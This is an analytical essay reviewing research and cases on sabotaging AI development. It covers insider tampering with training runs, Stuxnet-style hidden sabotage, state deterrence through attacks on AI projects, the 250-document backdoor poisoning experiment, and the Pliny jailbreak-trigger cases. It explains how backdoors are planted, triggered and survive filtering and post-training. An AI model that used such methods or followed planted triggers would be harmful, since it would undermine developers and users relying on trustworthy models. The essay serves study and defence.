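Every trace in the table has an innocent explanation, which is usually the right one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes failures as prevalent in training runs that now use tens of thousands of chips. The chips report errors, calculations return values that aren't numbers, and jobs hang. ByteDance built a management system to handle these failures. Suppose a team has 200 failed runs over a summer and a saboteur caused ten of them. An engineer who treats each failure as a possible attack will be wrong 95 per cent of the time, and will probably stop looking long before the end of the summer.

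If Jiemian's report is accurate, the ByteDance engineers' bafflement illustrates Banerjee's point that a fall in performance doesn't reveal its cause, because data, weights, code and hardware all affect the same score. To separate them, engineers have to change one thing at a time. They might rerun the last good checkpoint with a clean copy of the code. If the problem disappears, they suspect the code, and if it persists, they move on to the data or the machines. Each test may take hours on a small research project, but on a frontier model it could tie up thousands of chips, so the investigation adds to the delay that the saboteur wanted.

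An insider makes the fault even harder to trace. Someone who attends the meetings where colleagues discuss it knows what they plan to check next, and can remove or change the evidence first.

Even if the engineers find the faulty line, neither the code nor any measurement of the model will show whether someone wrote it by mistake or on purpose. To work that out, the company needs records of who changed what and when, protected so that the suspect can't edit them. But good records still identify only an account, which a colleague may have borrowed or an intruder may have stolen. ByteDance had identified a suspect within three months of the first alleged tampering, but it has not published the evidence that led to him, so outsiders can't judge how well it dealt with these problems.

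An industry insider quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, blamed a lack of permission isolation, meaning limits on which parts of a shared system each person can reach or change. The insider also said that real-time monitoring can detect people who abuse their permissions, but that it requires heavy investment and cooperation between departments. Isolation also protects innocent staff. If only three people can alter a file, an investigation can start with them while the rest of the team keeps working.

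### When the scores hold and the model still gets worse

Banerjee doesn't explain how an attack could make a model worse in real use and leave its benchmark scores intact, but simple arithmetic shows one way. Take a model that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and suppose that sabotage lowers this to 98 per cent. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the per-step rate multiplied by itself 50 times:

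- before the attack, 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61
- after the attack, 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The model would fail nearly two-thirds of users' long tasks, up from about 40 per cent. On a benchmark of 500 one-step questions, its expected score would drop from 495 to 490. Two runs of the same test often differ by that much by chance, so nobody would have reason to investigate. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes the actual effect smaller, but small losses of reliability still add up over long tasks.

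Benchmarks have other gaps. Tests in English can't show that a model has become worse in Korean. If the questions have leaked into the training data, the model can keep its score by remembering the answers while its general ability declines. Developers can narrow these gaps by testing on long tasks, keeping some tests private and tracking how often customers' tasks fail. But customers' complaints arrive late and, like a poor benchmark score, don't show what caused the problem.

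### Whether a late model counts as sabotaged

Banerjee and Aarne's report excludes attacks like the one alleged at ByteDance, which slow down AI development by introducing bugs and inefficiencies into the training infrastructure. They still call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China. Their definition of model sabotage covers making a deployed model perform worse, while their definition of integrity requires that nobody has tampered with the training infrastructure. By these definitions, the intern's alleged conduct would breach integrity without counting as model sabotage.

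There is a reasonable case for the narrower definition. A model that never gets built can't give anyone bad advice, and an auditor has nothing to examine. A definition that covered everything that delays a model would also be useless, since it would include data-centre fires, chip shortages and rivals hiring away the best engineers. Security staff already treat some of these as availability problems.

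Whether an attack produces a worse model or a late one often depends on how the victim responds, and the definition of sabotage shouldn't depend on that. Suppose someone corrupts a training run and the developer notices that the scores are poor. A developer in a hurry may release the weak model anyway, while a patient one spends two months finding the fault and releases a good model. The attacker did the same thing with the same access in both cases, but only the first would count as sabotage under the narrow definition.

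Sabotage should therefore include delaying or preventing the completion of a model through a secret or unauthorised change to the data, weights or software used in training. This definition excludes fires and chip shortages but covers the ByteDance allegations, including any runs that crashed without producing a model. It also fits what an attacker may want. An employee with a grudge over resources may care only that a rival project fails, and a state trying to hold back a competitor's programme may gain as much from a lost year as from a poor model.

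The change is modest for defenders, because the access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider programmes that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would protect training code as well as training data. It matters more for how companies measure the harm. Benchmark scores don't measure wasted computing time or the weeks engineers spent looking for a fault, so a company would have to log those losses separately and look for patterns, such as failures that keep hitting one project. Security exercises would also need to count lost time, because if testers could win only by making the released model worse, an attack that delayed its release by six months would be recorded as a successful defence.

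## States that sabotage technology: from Stuxnet to proposals for AI

The best-known cases of states sabotaging another country's technology concern Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet, malware that researchers identified in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Banerjee notes that it is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for part of a nuclear weapon. Banerjee treats both operations as precedents for model sabotage.

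### How Stuxnet hid the damage

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in thousands of centrifuges. Iran's standard model was an old design that broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the plant coped with this by using a protection system. Some valves cut off a failing centrifuge while the rest kept running, and others released gas when the pressure rose too high.

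The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but couldn't get out, and it kept the relief valves shut, probably by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors. The malware had recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack, so operators in the control room saw a plant running normally. The attack stopped before the gas could solidify, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and made the cause fairly easy to find. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

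A simpler version followed in 2009 and changed the speed of the rotors. It sped them up from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took each rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and may crack. Langner points out that most accounts wrongly credit this version with the 21-second recording. It suspended the plant's control program, which stopped the stored speed readings from updating. Rotor speed hardly ever changes, so the frozen readings looked correct without a recording.

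It is harder to say how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from international inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials told them that up to 10 per cent could fail in an ordinary year, or about 870 at the peak, so the plant seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth within a few months. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

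### Flawed blueprints and false calculations

Operation Merlin used a person instead of malware. Middle East Eye describes CIA cables in which the agency planned in 1996 to have a US national laboratory design a firing set, a key part of a nuclear device, with flaws so serious that nobody could make it work. The CIA hoped Iran would waste time, money and staff on it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling* reports that working out a functional design took nine months, and adding and testing the flaws took another eight. A group of experts then examined the result as an adversary might.

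A Russian émigré engineer, whom the CIA called Merlin, took the blueprints to Vienna in early 2000. According to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*, he had trouble finding the Iranians' address.

Nobody has shown publicly that the plan delayed Iran, and it may have helped Iran instead. Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up* relays journalist James Risen's account, in which experts thought Iran could compare the drawings with others it already had, find the flaw and learn from the rest. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Government Calls Three Former and Current CIA Officers to Testify* records that prosecutors rejected his claim that the flaws were obvious. False documents also make real ones harder to trust, which the operation's planners may not have considered. Emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?*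 (2015) quotes a Bloomberg report that inspectors would probably review the intelligence they had received about Iran for this reason.

A third case, made public in April 2026, is the closest of the three to AI because the attackers tampered with computation. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, built in 2005, that altered engineering programs as a computer loaded them, so that they produced slightly wrong results. The malware also copied itself to other machines on the same network, so an engineer who checked a result on a colleague's computer would probably have got the same wrong answer.

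SentinelOne couldn't identify all the programs that fast16 targeted. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed two, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The main attacks on them began only in simulations of high explosives, once the simulated material passed a threshold density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding weapon. One version then gradually reduced the pressure figures as density rose, aiming for 1 per cent of the true value at twice the threshold. If the reduction followed a straight line, a simulation that went 10 per cent past the threshold would show a pressure about 10 per cent too low, which an engineer could easily mistake for a fault in the model.

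In a short blog post, *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) says that Fast16 was almost certainly built by a state, probably the United States, and that the malware was used against Iran. Symantec thinks Fast16 probably delayed work on a nuclear weapon but doesn't know how the users reacted.

### Why hidden damage suited the attackers

If saboteurs secretly keep breaking a plant's machines, the owner has to find out why they are failing and may look in the wrong place, whereas the owner of a bombed plant knows what happened and can rebuild somewhere safer. Natanz suited this kind of attack because its staff had expected from the start that centrifuges would fail.

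In the Fast16 case, the victims' own troubleshooting may have added to the delay. The malware carried separate modifications for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added one for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that users saw strange results and went back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. Symantec admits that this is anecdotal, but if it is right, the victims mistook sabotage for a bad software release.

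Secrecy also protects the attacker from retaliation for as long as the victim doubts that an attack took place. This protection doesn't always last. The attackers extended Stuxnet's reach by making the 2009 version spread by itself, using stolen digital certificates and several previously unknown flaws in Windows. This also made it much easier to discover, and an antivirus company in Belarus noticed its odd behaviour.

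A training run for an AI model has some of the qualities that made Natanz a good target. It is expensive and takes months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that the outcome is also hard to predict even without bugs, which makes many cyberattacks harder to detect.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They are interested in sabotage more as a deterrent than as a way to slow a rival.

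*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten other states whether or not it succeeded in controlling it. It might lose control, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other states have reason to disable the project in either case, so a state that expects this has little reason to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

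They give an example of how such attacks might escalate. The last column of the table below is an inference about secrecy and isn't part of their example.

| Step | Examples | Would the victim know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Perhaps only that something is wrong |
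| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | Yes, though not always who did it |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation, not recommending that states attack each other's facilities. This is only partly convincing, because they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects and suggest measuring deterrence by the number of unknown software flaws that could disable a major project.

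For the threat to work, several things have to be true:

- Rivals must learn of a dangerous project early enough to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is all a spy needs at most AI companies.
- The project must be hard to protect. They say that no data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground can take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.
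- Governments must act rationally, and large stocks of AI chips must stay out of the hands of those that don't.
- The victim must recognise a limited attack as limited.
- States must prefer the risks of an attack to the risks of a rival's success.

The nuclear record gives mixed support for the idea that states would risk sabotaging a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear arsenals. Stuxnet did happen, but its target, Iran, was much weaker than the states that probably launched it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to hold between equals, where the victim can retaliate just as strongly. Leaders might fear superintelligence more than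 they feared the bomb, but Stuxnet doesn't show that they would risk sabotaging an equally powerful state.

### Where the deterrence argument is weakest

**Finding the project.** A data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that runs a chatbot, and a better training method doesn't show up in satellite pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can spy, and can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies, without revealing secrets. They call this idea speculative, and inspectors would have to rely on the integrity of another AI system.

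Time is a further difficulty. They most fear AI research that runs without people, which they say could fit ten years of progress into one. At that speed, AI would make ten months of ordinary progress while a government spent one month deciding whether its intelligence was sound.

A state that plans to sabotage dangerous AI projects needs a threshold low enough that it acts in time, but high enough that it doesn't attack an ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for sophisticated cyberattack skills, expert knowledge of virology and fully autonomous AI research. These are better guides than a vague term such as "human-level AI", but a company can automate its research gradually, so it may never be obvious when a rival should act. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining thresholds among the open-ended problems that have no final technical solution.

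They say a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival finds the risk unacceptable. So in practice, the most nervous government with the means to attack would set the limit for everyone, and its judgement might be poor.

A developer could divide its training among many sites so that no single attack would stop it. An attacker would then have to either hit many data centres, which is the top step of the escalation ladder and would mean a much bigger conflict, or give up on physical attack. Hendrycks and colleagues answer this only in part. They expect inspections to help if AI development comes to need less centralisation or less computing power, and they note that states can threaten things other than data centres.

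Cyberattacks are better suited to dispersed sites, which would have to share software and data, so corrupted training code could affect all of them. Good security may also discourage dispersal, because a company that follows the SL5 draft's limits on data transfers may end up with a single large target.

**Preventing escalation.** A victim may not be able to tell a cyberattack on a training run from the start of a wider war, especially if the data centre shares a power plant with a city. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the steps of escalation in advance and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want better cyberweapons, so that states don't need to use missiles. Remote sites would save lives in a physical attack, but they wouldn't prevent a leader from misreading the attacker's intentions.

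This proposal also conflicts with the secrecy that made the earlier operations useful. Deterrence requires a state to know that a rival can and will attack it, whereas covert sabotage works best when the victim thinks the failure is a bug. A government whose training run fails for no clear reason will probably try again. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably reply that the general threat is public even if each attack is secret. But to warn a rival, a state would at some point have to do something the rival could recognise, and would then lose its deniability.

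MAIM's most serious conflict, at least for anyone trying to protect AI systems, is with security, because MAIM works only if rivals can get into those systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers secure themselves against well-financed terrorist groups, which is far below the SL5 level, and treat security against the top operations of the most capable states as the more extreme option. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to stop the kind of tampering on which this form of deterrence depends. If their programme succeeded everywhere, states would have to rely on missiles. Success in only one country would give its rivals reason to attack before the defences were finished.

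### What a two-month delay is worth

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. To illustrate how much a successful attack might achieve, suppose this length doubles every four months and sabotage sets the victim back by *d* months without changing its later rate of progress. The length of the tasks the victim's models can complete is then 2^(−d/4) times what it would otherwise have been.

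| Delay | Share of the undelayed level |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% |
| 2 months | 71% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 8 months | 25% |

A two-month delay means that a developer has a model capable of tasks of about 11 hours when it would otherwise have had one capable of 16-hour tasks.

Whether this helps the attacker depends on how close the two sides are. If the victim was a year ahead, its models could handle tasks eight times as long as the attacker's models could. After the attack it is ten months ahead and its models can still handle tasks nearly six times as long, so the attacker has taken a considerable risk and remains far behind. If the victim was only one month ahead, the attacker is now one month ahead, with models that can handle tasks about 19 per cent longer.

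To benefit, the attacker must also use that month to break into networks before anyone can fix them, or to speed up its own research and so extend the lead. Otherwise the victim will soon have an equally good model and the lead will have made no difference. The true loss could be smaller than the table shows if the victim's researchers keep improving their methods while the training run is stuck, or larger if the victim needed the delayed model to help build the next one.

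### Whether AI is worth sabotaging yet

Banerjee and Aarne thought model sabotage was unlikely when they wrote, for two reasons. They saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, and AI did not yet play a key role in developing weapons. States have mostly sabotaged military technology or critical infrastructure, as with Stuxnet and with Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems.

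Fast16 supports this view but also shows its limits. If Symantec is right, the attackers targeted ordinary commercial engineering software because weapons researchers were using it. A general-purpose AI model could become a target for the same reason once a rival's weapons laboratory relied on it for important work.

By 2026 the clearest change was in hacking, where Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in the CyBench benchmark. A cyber force can use a model with that ability directly, without needing a weapons laboratory, so it is harder to say that AI is irrelevant to weapons. Still, a perfect benchmark score falls far short of the AI cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, which could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

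There is less evidence that armed forces depend on AI. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures measure potential spending, so they don't show what would stop working if a model failed.

The claim that there was no urgent race is also debatable. In 2024 a US government commission on relations with China had already recommended a Manhattan Project to build highly capable AI. A rival that took the recommendation seriously might start preparing to sabotage such a programme before it existed, since recruiting insiders and breaking into networks takes time.

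The sceptics could argue more convincingly that someone with access to a rival's training systems can copy the weights or learn the methods instead, and that sabotage might expose that access. A country that is behind usually gains more from copying the leader than from slowing it down, and a country that is well ahead has little need to do either. Sabotage makes most sense for a state that is close behind and can't copy fast enough, or one that thinks the leader is about to gain a permanent lead. These cases are fewer than talk of an AI arms race suggests, though they include the most dangerous one.

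None of these works gives an example of a state sabotaging a frontier model. Banerjee says he knows of only two cases in which a state successfully sabotaged a rival's technology programme, Stuxnet and Merlin, and neither involved an AI model. He adds that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, because victims don't like to admit them and attackers have no reason to. Fast16 shows he may be right. Somebody uploaded its main file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, nearly ten years before SentinelOne explained what it did, and even then almost none of the service's antivirus engines flagged it.

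## Poisoned public data: the 250-document experiment and cases outside the laboratory

An attacker can poison public web text without the government funding or access to the target's systems that the operations against Iran required. The difficulty depends on how much text the attacker has to publish. Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so for a frontier model that would mean billions of words, and the attack would become less practical with every generation.

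Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tried.

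### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

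A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000.

| Model size (parameters) | Usual training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

Each document started as ordinary text, then contained a trigger, then turned into random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally the rest of the time. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th token, it is

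perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

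With 250 documents, models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200. None of the attacks using 100 documents worked. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the outcome.

The experiment tested only three document counts, so the number needed could vary with model size between 100 and 250 without changing these results. The charts in Anthropic's account of the experiment give more detail because they track each model during training. The 600-million-parameter models began to fail after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest sizes after little more than 100. The number needed therefore seems to fall as model size increases over this range, if it changes at all.

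This model breaks only when somebody supplies the trigger, like the drone that fails only when it sees a certain marking, so the backdoor is subversion even though its effect looks like sabotage. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on certain websites to make models unusable when they retrieve those pages. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code shows up reliably only after further training has taught the model to do the task.

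### Other behaviours need other numbers

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Again, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage.

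The number was not always close to 250, however. In one test, Souly and colleagues used batches made up entirely of poisoned text, and the backdoor took hold after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and it makes only one update per batch however much poison the batch contains. A real attacker's pages would be scattered thinly through the data, so the need for separate updates wouldn't protect anyone. Still, 250 is a result for one backdoor under one set of conditions, and quoting it as a general threshold goes too far.

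The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80 per cent success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that a slightly different choice of data or permitted operations could have produced a different formula, so there is little reason to trust its exact form. But the raw results also show that dataset size has very little effect.

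Ordinary tests would probably miss these backdoors. On seven standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original, sometimes above it. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to strings that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor, but it soon stopped doing so as training continued on clean text.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

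The experiment found that the same number of poisoned documents works on small and large models alike, so it doesn't quite support the claim Banerjee and Aarne cite it for, that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Souly and colleagues do say that the attack gets easier in practice with larger training sets, because these draw on more of the web and give the attacker more places to insert 250 documents. But this only means attackers have more opportunity, and the experiment didn't find that larger models learn more readily from the poisoned documents.

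The evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning comes mainly from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of many sizes on poisoned datasets and found that the larger ones generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the relationship was statistically significant for two datasets, one that taught models to answer harmful questions and one that taught them a slanted opinion. In Google's Gemma-2 series, however, the larger versions appeared to be less susceptible, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that finding out why might help developers build more resistant models.

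Wan, Wallace and colleagues had found a similar result in an earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative when it contained a chosen phrase. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as the one with 770 million. Both experiments poisoned models after pre-training, so neither directly shows the effect of poisoned web pages in pre-training data.

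The findings fit together if two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, but the extra clean data dilutes the poison. Souly and colleagues give more or less this explanation and add that the dilution seems to be weak.

Dilution with clean text probably weakens a planted bias more than it weakens a backdoor. A backdoor's rare trigger appears almost nowhere in clean text, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. A slant in favour of a government can be offset, because the model is also trained on thousands of ordinary articles about that government. If this is right, the difficulty of planting a bias should depend on the proportion of poisoned text, even though the difficulty of planting a backdoor doesn't.

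*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* provides some support for this. It describes a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a liking for something through examples that appear unrelated to it. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, and the researchers conclude that the percentage matters here, not the count. On its own, the comparison could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough and doubling them added nothing. Still, it is a good reason not to apply the 250-document result to every kind of poisoning.

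### What a good filter would do to the attack

Developers filter their data, so most poisoned documents may never reach the model. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much filtering would help for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (the same 20 tokens per parameter). They assume the attacker still needs 250 documents to get past the filter. If the filter catches a fraction c of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish 250 ÷ (1 − c) of them.

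| Poison caught by the filter | Documents to publish | Tokens, at 1,150 per document | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

The figure of 1,150 tokens per document is too low. It seems to come from adding an average of 500 characters of ordinary text to an average of 650 random tokens, as if each character were a token. With the measured average of 1,680, the totals rise by nearly half, to 42 million and 420 million tokens, which doesn't affect the argument much.

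Banerjee and Aarne conclude from the tiny percentages in the last column that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. But the experiment they rely on showed that the number of poisoned documents matters, not the percentage. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them raises the number an attacker must produce from 250 to 250,000. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but 250,000 would take automation and a lot of websites, and somebody may well notice. The same arithmetic could equally support the argument that good filters are worth the money.

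A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each document as having an independent one in a thousand chance of getting past the filter, but filters respond to features of the text, so similar documents tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who has found a style that the filter accepts may still need only 250 documents, while one whose style it blocks could publish millions without getting any through. Near-identical copies are also easy to remove as duplicates. The percentage a filter catches in a test therefore mainly shows how well it works against the attacks that the testers thought of.

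Filters also throw away clean text, though Banerjee and Aarne point out that they have assumed this never happens. A filter that wrongly rejected one clean token in a thousand would discard 100 billion clean tokens, or about 350 for every poisoned token it catches in the 99.9 per cent case. Losing 0.1 per cent of the data might be acceptable, but a human reviewer looking for the attack in the rejected text would spend nearly all their time on clean pages.

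### From 13 billion parameters to a frontier model

The imagined model is about 385 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, and trains on 385 times as much text. The experiment covered only a 22-fold range of sizes. The steady results over that range give some support for extrapolating, but Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. Developers also often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that it will be cheap to run, while the experiment tested at most double that ratio, and only in its two smallest sizes.

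It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to make a model do anything worse than produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or drop their safety rules.

The largest gap between the experiment and released chat models is post-training. All 72 models had finished only pre-training, and nobody releases a chat model in that state. When the researchers fine-tuned their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia. About 100 corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent in a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

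This test made defence easier than it would be in practice, though, because the corrective examples dealt with the very behaviour that the backdoor had taught, and a real developer doesn't know what to correct. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it may well weaken a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but it is unlikely to include examples that teach the model not to write gibberish. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. They found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the data.

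Hidden behaviour can be more durable when developers add it after pre-training, as the sleeper agents experiment showed. An outsider who poisons web pages plants a backdoor during pre-training, so it has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues describe their attack as incomplete because they did not show that a backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

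### What the Pliny cases prove

Banerjee and Aarne write that "AI integrity attacks are already occurring in the wild." Their example is an attack by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They say Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train it.

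Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Figueroa and Pliny report that a prompt mentioning Pliny by name made R1 drop its restrictions, even without an internet connection. Pliny had kept a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and they infer that R1 must have learned from it. They add that the timing matched a prediction, made about six months earlier in an online discussion, of how long poisoned text would take to show up in new models.

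The account is right only if R1's training data included the collection, the collection caused the behaviour, and Pliny published it for that purpose. The first condition is quite likely met, given how widely developers collect public code. The article includes no training records to confirm it, but a model that can describe someone's work without searching was presumably trained on text about it.

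The second is less well supported. The prompt also asked the model to free itself from its rules, and such requests sometimes work on weakly protected models whatever name they contain. The article doesn't report anyone running the prompt again with an invented name, which would have been the obvious check. If R1 had refused that version, Pliny's name would look like a real trigger. The article also reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the repository.

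The best evidence that Pliny planted text on purpose concerns a different model. The Stack, a technology news site, reported Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text "seeded into the internet months ago". But by Pliny's own account, the model found that text with its search tool while it was answering. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher, told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it retrieves. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. Prompt injection doesn't alter the weights or the training data, so it breaches integrity only in NIST's broader sense.

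Banerjee gives another example in an essay he published while still working on the longer report. He says that Pliny inadvertently backdoored Grok 4, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Posts on X were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and xAI trained Grok on posts from X. A very short prompt with Pliny's name could then remove the safety rules. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny was deliberately poisoning anything.

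If that is what happened, an accident had the same result as an attack, and it is in some ways more worrying because nobody had tried to get past the filters. But there is again a competing explanation. Willison (2025) noted that Grok 3, the previous model, apparently searched X for relevant posts as part of every reply. People found that if they posted an instruction with a unique made-up word, Grok would follow the instruction whenever a user typed that word. If Grok 4 also searched X, posts about Pliny could have reached it in the same way, without affecting its training.

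Running the prompt on Grok 4 with search switched off could settle this. The DeepSeek case is stronger on this point because the prompt reportedly worked offline. Together, the two cases make it plausible that public text has given commercial models something like a backdoor. They don't establish that an outsider has deliberately attacked a model's training, and *AI Integrity* should have said so.

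### Pravda and the shortage of good sources

An outsider might also try to plant systematic bias, and the usual example is the Pravda network. Banerjee describes it as roughly 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles optimised for AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and warned that they repeated the network's claims. It did not release its prompts, so other researchers couldn't repeat the test.

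A later preliminary study, which Banerjee cites, found disinformation in only 5 per cent of chatbot responses. Almost all of the few references to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers thought these gaps in coverage, or "data voids", explained the results better than manipulation of training data did. If only one site discusses an obscure claim, a chatbot that searches for the claim is likely to cite that site.

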